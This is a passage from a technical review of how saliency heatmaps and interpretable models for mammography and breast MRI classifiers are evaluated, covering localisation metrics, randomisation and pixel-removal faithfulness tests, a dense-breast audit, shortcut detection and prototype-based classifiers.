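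*Deep transfer learning for breast cancer detection in underserved regions* (Obaid, Odeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score, with the Grad-CAM heat mainly inside the mass in 29 of 34 cases (85%). The cases came from 34 patients at a Palestinian hospital. A U-Net outlined the suspected mass, software cropped the image around it, and a second network, VGG16, classified the crop as benign or malignant. The classification was right in 31 cases. In four of the other five heatmaps, the heat extended into the surrounding tissue. In the fifth, which was for the only cancer the system missed, it was spread over normal tissue.

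The Palestinian images had no outlines drawn by radiologists, so "inside the mass" means inside the area that the U-Net marked. The U-Net averaged a Dice of only 0.74 on the American images used to test it. If it marked the wrong area in a Palestinian mammogram, the crop would show that area, and heat in its middle would still count as correct. Obaid and colleagues also do not define "mainly" numerically. With only 34 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 85% runs from roughly 70% to 94%.

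Obaid and colleagues suggest flagging a case for review when the heatmap's peak falls outside the marked area. This check might have caught the missed cancer, but it would be less likely to catch the two benign masses that the network classified as malignant, because the heat in those images lay at least partly on the mass.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

| Study | What the heatmap covered | Reference | Measure | Result |
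|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerekci and colleagues | Whole breast, two views | Radiologists' boxes | Hit rate, 15-pixel tolerance | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Pertuz and colleagues | Whole mammogram | Radiologists' outlines | Median Dice, best cut-off for each lesion | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Sampaio and Cordeiro | Whole mammogram | Radiologists' boxes | Share of masses with IoU above 0.3 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* | Whole breast, in windows | Radiologists' boxes | Hit rate, 48-pixel tolerance | 0.56 and 0.64 |
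| Camurdan and colleagues | Whole breast | Radiologists' boxes | Coverage | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Obaid and colleagues | Crop around the mass | The system's own outline | Heat "mainly" on the mass | 0.85 |

Pesapane and colleagues compare three of these studies and warn that their figures cannot be pooled. The figures cannot be ranked either, because the same heatmap can score well on one measure and badly on another. The heatmap in the worked example has 80 of its 400 hot pixels on a 100-pixel lesion. It would score a hit in the pointing game if its peak was among those 80 pixels. Its coverage would be 0.80 and its Dice score 0.32, but it would fail Sampaio and Cordeiro's rule because its IoU is only 0.19.

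Cropping changes the chance level more than anything else in the table. If a mass fills half of a crop, a score of 85% is 1.7 times chance. On a whole mammogram with a chance level of 6%, a hit rate of 41% would be nearly seven times chance, and therefore the better result by this measure.

Lesion size has a similar effect. A dataset with many large cancers gives higher hit rates and Dice scores for the same heatmaps. None of the six studies in the table reports a chance level to correct for this.

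Tolerances given in pixels are hard to compare because a pixel covers different amounts of tissue in different images. The 48-pixel tolerance in the study of full-resolution windows is a smaller share of the image than the 15-pixel tolerance of Cerekci and colleagues. It is about 2% of the height of the cropped full-resolution images, which were about 2,500 pixels high, while 15 pixels is about 3% of a 512-pixel image.

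The result also depends on how the lesion is marked. A box drawn tightly around an oval mass covers about 27% more area than the mass, so a heatmap peak in the corner of the box counts as a hit even though it lies on normal tissue. Even a careful outline of a cluster of calcifications contains mostly the tissue between them. Pesapane and colleagues add that tissue outside the lesion can contribute to a prediction for good reasons, so heat there is not necessarily an error.

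Comparisons within a study are safer because the images and references stay the same, but the results still depend on the measure. In the pointing game of Cerekci and colleagues, which checks whether the heatmap's highest point falls on a cancer, Grad-CAM++ hit fewer cancers than Grad-CAM. In all three of Sampaio and Cordeiro's versions of GMIC, it found more masses than Grad-CAM but also marked more false regions. Larger hot areas would explain the GMIC result, since they reach more lesions and more normal tissue, but they would not move the highest point onto a cancer.

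## Whether heatmaps show what the classifier used

A heatmap may fall on the lesion without showing what the classifier used, and a faithful heatmap may miss the lesion. Jaheen, citing Ciardiello, D’Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the black box*, therefore treats location alone as weak evidence of a good explanation.

Testing faithfulness means changing the network or the image and recording what happens to the heatmap or the score.

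### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed a heatmap, replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, and computed the heatmap again for the same image. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that hardly changes cannot depend on that learning. In one version of the test, they randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the first layer. In another, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

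In a related test, researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels does not depend on any real connection between images and labels.

Plain pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their heatmaps stayed almost the same even after every weight had been randomized. Their heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without training. These two methods could presumably draw a crisp outline of a spiculated mass using a network that had never processed a mammogram.

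With Integrated Gradients, the heatmap for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. The positive and negative signs were scrambled, however, so the method passes only if the comparison keeps them.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. One measure Adebayo and colleagues used is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. By this measure, Grad-CAM's heatmaps on their largest network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

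In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the test to chest X-rays, using eight heatmap methods on classifiers for collapsed lungs and for pneumonia. A method passed if its heatmaps before and after randomisation were less similar than its heatmaps for two different X-rays, averaged over 50 random pairs. Five methods failed for collapsed lungs and two for pneumonia.

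Grad-CAM passed the random-weight test for both diseases, but so did Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, contrary to the earlier result. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of the image, matched the radiologists' outlines best but failed the test for both diseases. This is good evidence that a method can locate disease well without showing what the classifier used. XRAI was also the only method that located disease significantly better than a fixed map of where disease had occurred in earlier X-rays.

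Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two sets of heatmaps. They treat a large difference as a weakness of the method, but two networks can reach similar accuracy using different features, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. *Evaluating Explainability*, a 2025 framework, tests whether heatmaps of a synthetic mammogram stay consistent when the radiation dose or rotation changes, and treats consistency as separate from plausibility. Consistency is also separate from faithfulness, since a fixed filter that ignores the classifier could be very consistent.

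### Why a pass proves little

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise does extremely well in the random-weight test. The reason lies in the formula for SSIM, which compares small patches of two heatmaps, A and B:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the average value in a patch and σ² is the variance. σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how far the two heatmaps rise and fall together, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the second fraction is also close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that produces meaningless speckle gets an excellent score. Plain gradients resemble noise, which may be partly why they pass.

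A faithful heatmap should also stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised, because those layers cannot use any part of the image that the lower layers do not respond to. On a mammogram, the black area beside the breast could be such a part, and a good heatmap would leave it blank for both the original and the randomised network. In ResNets, skip connections carry much of the signal past a randomised layer, and Binder and colleagues found that the outputs before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated.

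They also compared the random-weight test with an occlusion test, which blurred parts of the image and measured how the score changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the occlusion test, although it does badly on the random-weight test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the task. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

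The test is most useful for casting doubt on a method, because a heatmap that changes with the weights can still mark the wrong place. Grad-CAM's averaging sometimes causes this error.

### Removing the hottest pixels

Pixel-removal tests keep the network and change the image. The deletion test that Hariadi and colleagues ran on tomosynthesis images is one example.

Removing pixels can make an image unnatural, as Score-CAM's masks do, so the classifier's score may fall because of the hole rather than the lost tissue. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on images with holes, but *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shape of the hole can then reveal the correct class.

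Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and the retrained network can use the hole to classify the image. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap scores poorly. In breast images, a heatmap that closely traced spiculated masses would leave spiculated holes, and the retrained network could use their shape in the same way.

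The results also depend on the order of removal, since some methods do well when the test removes the hottest pixels first and badly when it removes the coldest first. Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills each missing pixel with a value interpolated from its neighbours, plus a little noise. This makes the removed area hard to recognise, and the two orders then give much more consistent results. ROAD also needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

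Interpolation can erase a half-millimetre calcification almost completely, but filling in a large mass from its edges may leave a smooth pale patch that still looks like a mass.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a heatmap improved its ROAD score in most comparisons, even though blurring adds no information about the classifier. Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps may therefore have an unfair advantage over speckled ones such as those from Integrated Gradients.

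### How the removal test changes the result on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much these choices matter in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They used breast MRI, which images the breast in slices using a strong magnet and radio waves. Their classifier, a vision transformer, sorted single breasts into no lesion, benign and malignant. They had 1,022 samples and used 116 of them for testing.

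The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% of the image, hottest first, and averaged the classifier's confidence over all the steps. A lower average means a more faithful heatmap. They filled the removed patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the image. They also tried attention masking, which excludes the patches from the transformer's calculations.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in image | White | Attention masking |
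|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients for the chosen class. When patches were replaced with black, all the methods scored within 0.01 of a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. The black value was far outside the range of the real images, so removing almost any patch probably disrupted the classifier's output. When patches were removed by attention masking instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.176 better than random. Researchers who used only black patches might have concluded that none of these heatmaps was faithful.

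Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the kind of replacement. This is slightly overstated for the two best methods, which swapped places but never differed by more than 0.01 and had overlapping confidence intervals. The lower ranks are also uncertain, because the average for GMAR, another attention method, with attention masking is 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another. GMAR ranks ahead of HiResCAM on the first figure but behind it on the second.

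The best method also depended on which part of the test the researchers used. Grad-CAM scored best when they restored the hottest patches to an empty image (0.637, against 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout; higher is better). When they counted only the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout scored best (0.110 against 0.117; lower is better).

Computing the heatmap for a chosen class made a larger difference. To compare Grad-CAM fairly with plain attention rollout, which ignores the class, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM heatmaps over the three classes, using the absolute value of each gradient. Grad-CAM's deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random order. Attention rollout scored 0.413, worse than ordinary Grad-CAM but better than the averaged version. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage evidently came from using the class.

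Grad-CAM did as well as or better than all the other class-specific methods over the full removal test, even though its heatmap was more diffuse than theirs in the cancer that the paper shows. A reader choosing by eye would probably have preferred one of the tidier heatmaps.

These rankings come from a transformer that was right only 57% of the time, so they may not apply to CNNs or even to better transformers. HiResCAM's poor results do not contradict the proof by Draelos and Carin, because that proof covers networks with a much simpler final stage. The study is more useful as evidence about the tests than as a guide to choosing a heatmap method.

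### Filling in the lesion

Pixel removal follows the heatmap, wherever its heat lies. Jaheen added a test that asks directly how much the classifier relied on the lesion:

1. Record the classifier's total for "malignant".
2. Fill in the lesion and a 5 mm margin using the surrounding tissue, and record how far the total falls.
3. Do the same for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.
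4. Subtract the average fall for those regions from the fall for the lesion.

If filling in the lesion lowers the total by 1.2 and filling in the other regions lowers it by 0.2 on average, the lesion's reliance score is 1.0. The subtraction removes much of the effect of simply altering the image. A score near zero means that the classifier relied on the lesion no more than on random tissue, so a heatmap that highlighted the lesion would be suspect even if it looked sensible.

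The test needs lesion outlines. Filling in a dense mass changes the image more than filling in a piece of fat, so the comparison regions do not completely cancel the effect of the filling itself. The test can also underestimate how much the classifier used a mass. If it responds both to the mass and to distorted tissue 2 cm away, the distortion may keep the classifier's score high after the mass is filled in.

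### Dense and non-dense breasts

Jaheen combined all of these tests to audit whether heatmaps work as well for women with dense breasts as for other women. If they don't, the women whose mammograms are hardest to read would also get the least reliable explanations.

The audit used 1,345 malignant views from CBIS-DDSM, 632 of dense breasts and 713 of non-dense ones. Jaheen trained three kinds of CNN (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) five times each, holding out a different fifth of the patients each time, so no classifier was tested on patients it had trained on. The average AUC on all the views, including benign ones, was 0.79, lower in dense breasts (0.755) than in non-dense ones (0.820).

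Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion each produced heatmaps for the 1,345 views. Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% in the others. Chance hits cannot explain this gap, since a random point would have hit slightly more often in the dense breasts. The table gives the gaps for all three methods, with negative numbers where heatmaps were worse in dense breasts. The columns in bits compare how hot the lesion was relative to the rest of the breast.

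| Heatmap method | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted | Bits, unadjusted | Bits, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

The adjustment accounts for case mix, meaning the different kinds of lesions and images in the two groups. Calcifications made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and heatmaps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on masses. Even if density had no effect, these differences alone would produce a gap of roughly (0.587 − 0.318) × 1.81 = 0.49 bits. The full adjustment also covers the size of the lesion and the breast, the view, ill-defined margins, multiple lesions and an indicator of how the film was scanned.

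Measured in bits, case mix accounted for 81% of the Grad-CAM gap, all of the Integrated Gradients gap and about half of the occlusion gap. Only the occlusion gap remained statistically significant in the main analysis. It was −0.56 bits, which means the ratio of heat on the lesion to heat elsewhere was 32% lower in dense breasts.

Even that gap depended on the model and the analysis. It was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet but only −0.07 for ResNet-50. When Jaheen let the effect of case mix differ between heatmap methods, the gaps shrank to between −0.17 and −0.24 bits, and none was significant. The remaining differences in hits were also not significant after Jaheen corrected for the number of tests. In masses alone, Grad-CAM's peak missed 12 more lesions per 100 in dense breasts, but this result was exploratory.

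Whether to adjust for lesion type is also debatable. Dense tissue can hide a mass, so calcifications may make up more of the cancers that radiologists find in dense breasts. The high share of calcifications would then be partly an effect of density, and adjusting for lesion type would remove some of the effect under study. Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits with adjustment only for breast size, view and scanning. For a woman with dense breasts, the unadjusted gap is arguably what matters, since it describes the heatmaps that women like her would get.

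### What caused the gap

Part of the gap comes from the images. Jaheen computed a map without a classifier by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small bright spots. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions stand out less there. The gap was 0.42 bits larger for the classifiers' Grad-CAM heatmaps and 0.83 bits larger for their occlusion heatmaps, but only the occlusion difference stayed significant after correction.

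When Jaheen replaced every learned weight with a random one, Grad-CAM showed no density gap in any of the three kinds of CNN, and Integrated Gradients showed none in ResNet-50, the only network tested with it. The gap therefore depends on something the classifiers learned, not on the images alone. Adebayo and colleagues used random weights differently, to test whether individual heatmaps changed.

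Jaheen used ROAD to remove between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the hottest pixels lowered the total more than removing the coldest ones did. After adjustment, this effect did not differ significantly between dense and non-dense breasts.

That result is encouraging, but the test is not demanding. The coldest pixels may often lie in plain fat, which few classifiers would use, so a heatmap that only marked bright tissue might pass too. Jaheen does not report a pixel-removal score for the map of bright spots. That score would have shown how much of the success required a classifier.

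In the lesion-reliance test, the classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, by 0.34 units of the malignant total before adjustment and 0.24 after it. Heatmaps with less heat on the lesion may therefore be accurate, because the classifier may have used the lesion less. Changing the heatmaps to highlight more lesions in dense breasts would make them more plausible but could make them less faithful to the classifier. It would be better to improve the classifier.

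The audit has important limits. It covers one collection of digitised film, and readers graded the density by eye. Every view contains a lesion that a radiologist found, so the classifiers only had to tell malignant from benign. Cancers completely hidden by dense tissue are therefore missing. When Jaheen retrained the networks for Grad-CAM from different random starting points, the adjusted gap varied as much between training runs as between kinds of CNN.

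### When heat away from the lesion makes sense

A classifier may have good reason to use tissue outside the lesion. Luo and colleagues' classifier of cancer types did better when the image crops included a wide border around the tumour. Radiologists also compare the two breasts for asymmetry, so tissue in the healthy breast may help support a diagnosis.

The case is stronger for models that predict future cancer, because there may not be a lesion yet. In *Longitudinal Interpretability of Deep-Learning based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model*, Klanecek, Wang and colleagues studied Mirai, which estimates a woman's five-year breast cancer risk from the four standard mammogram images. For each of 1,210 examinations of women who developed cancer within six years, they computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to every pixel and added up the values in each breast. They then tested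 whether the cancer appeared in the breast with the larger total.

When the cancer was already detectable, this identified the correct side with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC was still 0.91 two years before the cancer, but fell steadily to 0.51 at six years, which is no better than guessing. Pesapane and colleagues summarise a fuller study by the same group, which used several heatmap methods. In about the last year before the cancer, the model behaved like a detector, relying on small areas. From one to three years before, it seemed to pick up early signs. More than three years before, the heat spread over more general features of the breast, such as density.

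This is medically reasonable, since dense breasts carry a higher risk and density usually affects both sides. However, a heatmap method that had stopped working would also give an AUC of about 0.5. The good results near diagnosis show that the gradients can contain information about the side, but not that the gradients are right six years earlier. Changing the density of both breasts in an image and recording Mirai's prediction would be a more direct test.

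*SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another risk model. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps show more concentrated heat in the left breast 2.34 years before a left-sided cancer than 4.38 years before. The paper reports that the heat closely followed the lesion's growth, but the figure covers only two selected examinations of one patient, which is too little evidence to support that claim.

### Telling useful context from a shortcut

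Heat outside the lesion can also reveal a shortcut. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) examined three transformers trained to classify masses in VinDr-Mammo. In some images the transformers gave weight to regions outside the breast, such as chest fat. The paper shows only a few examples, but its method also scores each image from the breast area, so a developer could use it to search a whole dataset for suspicious cases.

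Many shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 features of patients, machines and scanning settings in a breast MRI collection. The two strongest misleading signals were the strength of the scanner's magnet, which affects the entire image, and the orientation of the image. If a classifier recognises a strong magnet from the fine grain of the tissue, its heatmap may highlight the lesion because the grain is visible there too.

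Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, looked for four shortcuts: the view markers printed on the image, the source of the data, the type of examination and the scanner model. They had 120,112 American examinations, 3,467 with cancer (2.9%), and 16,693 British ones, 5,655 with cancer (33.9%).

A classifier could exploit this without finding a single tumour. The British examinations account for 62.0% of all the cancers but only 8.6% of the examinations without cancer. If a classifier gave every British examination the same high score and every American one the same low score, its AUC on the combined data would be

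0.5 + (0.620 − 0.086) / 2 = 0.77

Within either country, its AUC would be 0.5. Comparing the combined AUC with the AUC within each country is therefore a simple way to expose this shortcut without a heatmap.

Tsue and colleagues used four checks. They compared how common cancer was, and how the classifier's scores were distributed, with and without each feature. They also tested whether a model could predict the feature from the image, and whether the classifier performed differently on cases that fitted the misleading pattern and cases that went against it. In the two-country example, the cases against the pattern would be American women with cancer and healthy British women. A classifier that did well on these could not be relying mainly on the country.

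To reduce the shortcuts, the researchers removed the view markers, balanced the datasets and left out diagnostic examinations, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem.

A heatmap is most useful here for suggesting what to edit, such as a printed marker or the tissue around a tumour, before running the classifier again. To test whether the classifier used asymmetry between the breasts, a developer can replace the healthy breast with a mirror image of the suspicious one, which removes the asymmetry without changing the suspicious breast.

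A change in the score after such an edit shows that the classifier used the feature, provided the edit looks natural, but not that the feature is medically useful. A medically useful feature should still help the classifier among women examined on the same scanner and for the same reason, and also at another hospital.

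## Classifiers with explanations built in

A post-hoc heatmap needs testing because it comes from a separate calculation. Some researchers would rather build classifiers that compute the score from parts a reader can inspect. Pesapane and colleagues reviewed 14 mammography studies and placed six in this group.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach in *IAIA-BL* with the example of a vase. A heatmap that highlights the vase explains well why a classifier decided that a picture contains one. But if the classifier has to decide whether the vase's pattern is Roman or Asian, the heatmap highlights the pattern in both cases and does not explain the choice. Similarly, a radiologist looking at a mass already knows where it is and needs to know whether the classifier responded to a spiculated margin or to something else.

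They add that radiologists recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so scores of 5% and 95% lead to the same recommendation. A score below 2% could spare a woman the biopsy, but few radiologists would cancel one because of an unexplained number.

### GMIC: a heatmap that chooses where to look

GMIC, the globally-aware multiple instance classifier, comes from the New York University group that later built the ultrasound system with its own heatmaps. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe it in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*. It works in five steps:

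1. A low-cost CNN, with a quarter of the usual filters in each layer, processes the whole mammogram at 2,944 × 1,920 pixels. Its last feature maps have 46 × 30 cells.
2. Another layer turns these feature maps into two heatmaps, one for benign and one for malignant findings, with values between 0 and 1.
3. Software rescales the two heatmaps, adds them and finds the block of 4 × 4 cells with the highest sum, which corresponds to a patch of 256 × 256 pixels. It sets those cells to zero and repeats the search until it has six patches.
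4. A second, more powerful CNN processes the six patches at full resolution. Each patch gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
5. A final layer combines the weighted patch features with the highest value of each feature map from step 1 and produces the scores.

The six patches cover about 7% of the image, so GMIC can examine fine detail without running a large network on the whole mammogram. GMIC is trained much like the ultrasound system, with breast-level labels and a penalty on heatmap values. In GMIC, however, the average of each heatmap's highest values is only a provisional score, which the software compares with the label during training.

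On 14,148 test examinations, the best group of five GMIC models reached an AUC of 0.930 for cancer. An ordinary ResNet-34 averaged 0.736, but Shen and colleagues raised this to 0.889 by adding the same kind of heatmap layer. On the Finnish mammograms, however, GMIC's AUC was only 0.571.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the heatmap matters to the second CNN. That CNN alone reached an AUC of 0.898 with patches from the heatmap, but only 0.629 with random patches, which shows that the heatmap highlights useful tissue. The tomosynthesis study that used Grad-CAM regions for radiomics did not make this comparison.

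It does not show that the heatmap fully explains the final score, because Step 5 also uses the highest values of the first CNN's feature maps, with separate weights. A feature could therefore have little effect on the heatmap and a large effect on the score. The vase objection also still applies, since a red cell over a mass doesn't show which feature made it red.

### The best classifier and the best heatmap

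The GMIC model that located lesions best had an average Dice coefficient of 0.325 for malignant lesions and 0.240 for benign ones. For example, a highlighted area the same size as the lesion would score about 0.325 if it overlapped a third of the lesion. Scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.231 for malignant lesions. The averages exclude lesions that radiologists could not see on the mammogram even in hindsight. About a third of the examinations with biopsies had such lesions.

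The best localiser was a somewhat worse classifier. Its AUC for cancer was 0.886, while single models chosen for their classification averaged between 0.909 and 0.915. Those models are a fairer comparison than the 0.930, which comes from averaging several models.

Shen and colleagues then varied the share of heatmap cells that go into the provisional score. They trained five models for each setting:

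| Cells averaged | AUC, malignant | Dice, malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cell only | 0.890 | 0.127 |
| Top 1% | 0.906 | 0.190 |
| Top 2% | 0.916 | 0.203 |
| Top 3% | 0.913 | 0.228 |
| Top 5% | 0.912 | 0.172 |
| Top 10% | 0.914 | 0.156 |
| Top 20% | 0.907 | 0.126 |
| All cells | 0.903 | 0.065 |

Using all cells instead of the top 3% lowered the AUC by only 0.010, within the variation between training runs, but cut Dice by more than two thirds. Training for classification evidently does little to make the heatmap match the lesion. Using a larger share of cells also makes the hot areas broader. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that no single share suits lesions of every size. In one of their examples, the heatmap marks only part of a large area of malignant calcifications.

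### Comparing a mass with stored examples

The classifier built by Barnett and colleagues comes closer to explaining its predictions. It takes a crop around a mass that a radiologist has already marked and scores the mass for three margin types: circumscribed, indistinct (blurred) and spiculated. It then computes the probability of cancer from those scores alone.

1. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 turn the crop into a grid of 14 × 14 cells, each with 512 numbers.
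2. The classifier compares every cell with 11 stored examples, called prototypes. Each prototype consists of the 512 numbers for one cell of a real training image. Four come from circumscribed margins, three from indistinct ones and four from spiculated ones.
3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities, about 5% of the 196 cells.
4. Weighted sums of these 11 averages give a score for each margin type.
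5. A further weighted sum turns the three margin scores into a probability of cancer.

The similarity between a cell and a prototype is

s = log( (d + 1) / (d + ε) )

where d is the squared distance between their two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 10 gives about 0.1. The radiologist can look at the training image behind each prototype, the matching area in the new image and the amount each match added to the margin score.

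The last step is short enough to print:

y = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y − 155)/100))

Suppose the three margin scores are −5, −6 and 10. Then y = 80 + 60 + 60 = 200, and the probability is 0.61. If the indistinct score were 4 instead of −6, y would fall to 100 and the probability to 0.37.

This is odd, because radiologists generally regard an indistinct margin as suspicious. Barnett and colleagues describe the formula as consistent with medical knowledge, but a later paper from the same group describes indistinct margins as moderately raising the probability. The contradiction is a good argument for this kind of model, since a radiologist can read one line and find the questionable weight, which a heatmap would have hidden.

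### Teaching the classifier where to look

Prototypes alone did not make the classifier use the relevant tissue. Barnett and colleagues first tried ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network that works well on photographs of birds. It reached high accuracy on their mammograms, but it used medically irrelevant areas.

A radiologist marked the part of the lesion's margin that showed its type on 30 images. Training penalized the model for matching a prototype to areas outside the marked part on these images, and outside the lesion on the rest. It also penalized any match with a prototype of the wrong margin type.

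The Duke University data contained 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients. The researchers left out 579 masses with obscured margins and 41 with microlobulated margins (small scallops along the edge), which together made up more than half of the collection. The classifier therefore has no category for obscured margins, the most common type in the data.

On the 78 test images, the model reached an average AUC of 0.951 for margin type, compared with 0.947 for an ordinary VGG-16. For cancer, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists' estimates. The cancer comparison used only 75 images, so these differences are uncertain.

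Barnett and colleagues also measured how much of the hottest 5% of the crop lay on the lesion and how much lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked. The shares were 94% and 41% for their classifier, and 45% and 21% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16. The 21% has a confidence interval from 5% to 43%, so their classifier's advantage is less certain on the margin than on the lesion.

They conclude that VGG-16 used confounding information, meaning irrelevant image content of the kind that produces shortcuts, but their figures only compare the two kinds of heatmap and cannot establish what VGG-16 used. Grad-CAM's averaging can put heat in the wrong place in VGG-16, and they warn that a post-hoc heatmap may not match the network's reasoning. ProtoPNet, whose score is computed from its matches, reached only 51% on the lesion, so most of the improvement probably came from the annotations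 and other training changes rather than from using prototypes.

### The same classifier at other sites

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested the classifier on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that makes detection software. They also corrected an error in the original VGG-16 comparison, which raised the share of the Grad-CAM heatmap that fell on the lesion in the Duke images from 45% to 64%.

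| Measure | Classifier | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | Prototypes with annotations | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| AUC for margin type | VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Share of hottest area in the lesion box | Prototypes with annotations | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Share of hottest area in the lesion box | ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Share of hottest area in the lesion box | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
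| Share of hottest area in the lesion box | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM++ | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The iCAD column covers spiculated margins only, because the company had not labelled the other types.

Grad-CAM's 0.16 is very low. The crops had a border of about 100 pixels around the lesion box, so a square box wider than 133 pixels would fill more than 16% of the crop, and Grad-CAM did worse than chance on masses larger than that.

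Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can carry over to new hospitals even when accuracy does not. But only the location part of the explanation carried over. The classifier was supposed to improve on heatmaps by giving a reason, and at Emory the reasons were often wrong. Its AUC for indistinct margins there was 0.50, no better than guessing. A radiologist would have seen the right area highlighted alongside an unreliable description of the margin.

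True performance may be somewhat better than these figures. Radiologists often disagree about margins, and one radiologist labelled all the margins at Duke, while several labelled them at the other sites. The Emory boxes were also looser, which makes it easier for heat to fall inside them.

### Using lesion masks during training

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable CNN-based model for mass classification in mammography*, also train a classifier to focus on the mass. They had noticed that their earlier network often ignored the mass and responded to nearby calcifications or dense tissue.

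They first trained a DenseNet121 on lesion masks, which show a mass only as a white shape on black. They then trained the same kind of network on the real crops, with a penalty for differences between its internal heatmap and the one from the mask network. The heatmap is the average of the squared values in the last feature maps:

F(i, j) = (1/C) Σₖ Aₖ(i, j)²

Here C is the number of feature maps. On 274 masses, the penalty raised accuracy from 67.9% to 86.1%. A new patient's crop does not need a mask, but someone still has to find the mass first.

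The better accuracy suggests that the masks helped, but they may also have removed useful information, since calcifications can be a sign of cancer, as Li and colleagues point out. The formula for F ignores the class, as Eigen-CAM does, so the heatmap cannot show which responses counted towards "malignant".

The paper also offers an explanation in terms of clinically relevant semantic features, but there are only two, "Lesion" and "Background". To label each cell of the 7 × 7 heatmap, software replaces the matching patch of the image, once with a version that emphasises variation in texture ("Lesion") and once with what remains ("Background"). The cell gets the label of the replacement that changes the feature maps less.

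This can help a reader check whether the heatmap highlights the mass. However, the labels are much cruder than BI-RADS descriptors such as shape and margin, and the classifier does not compute its score from them, so the explanation is post-hoc even though the training is not.

### AsymMirai: a map of differences

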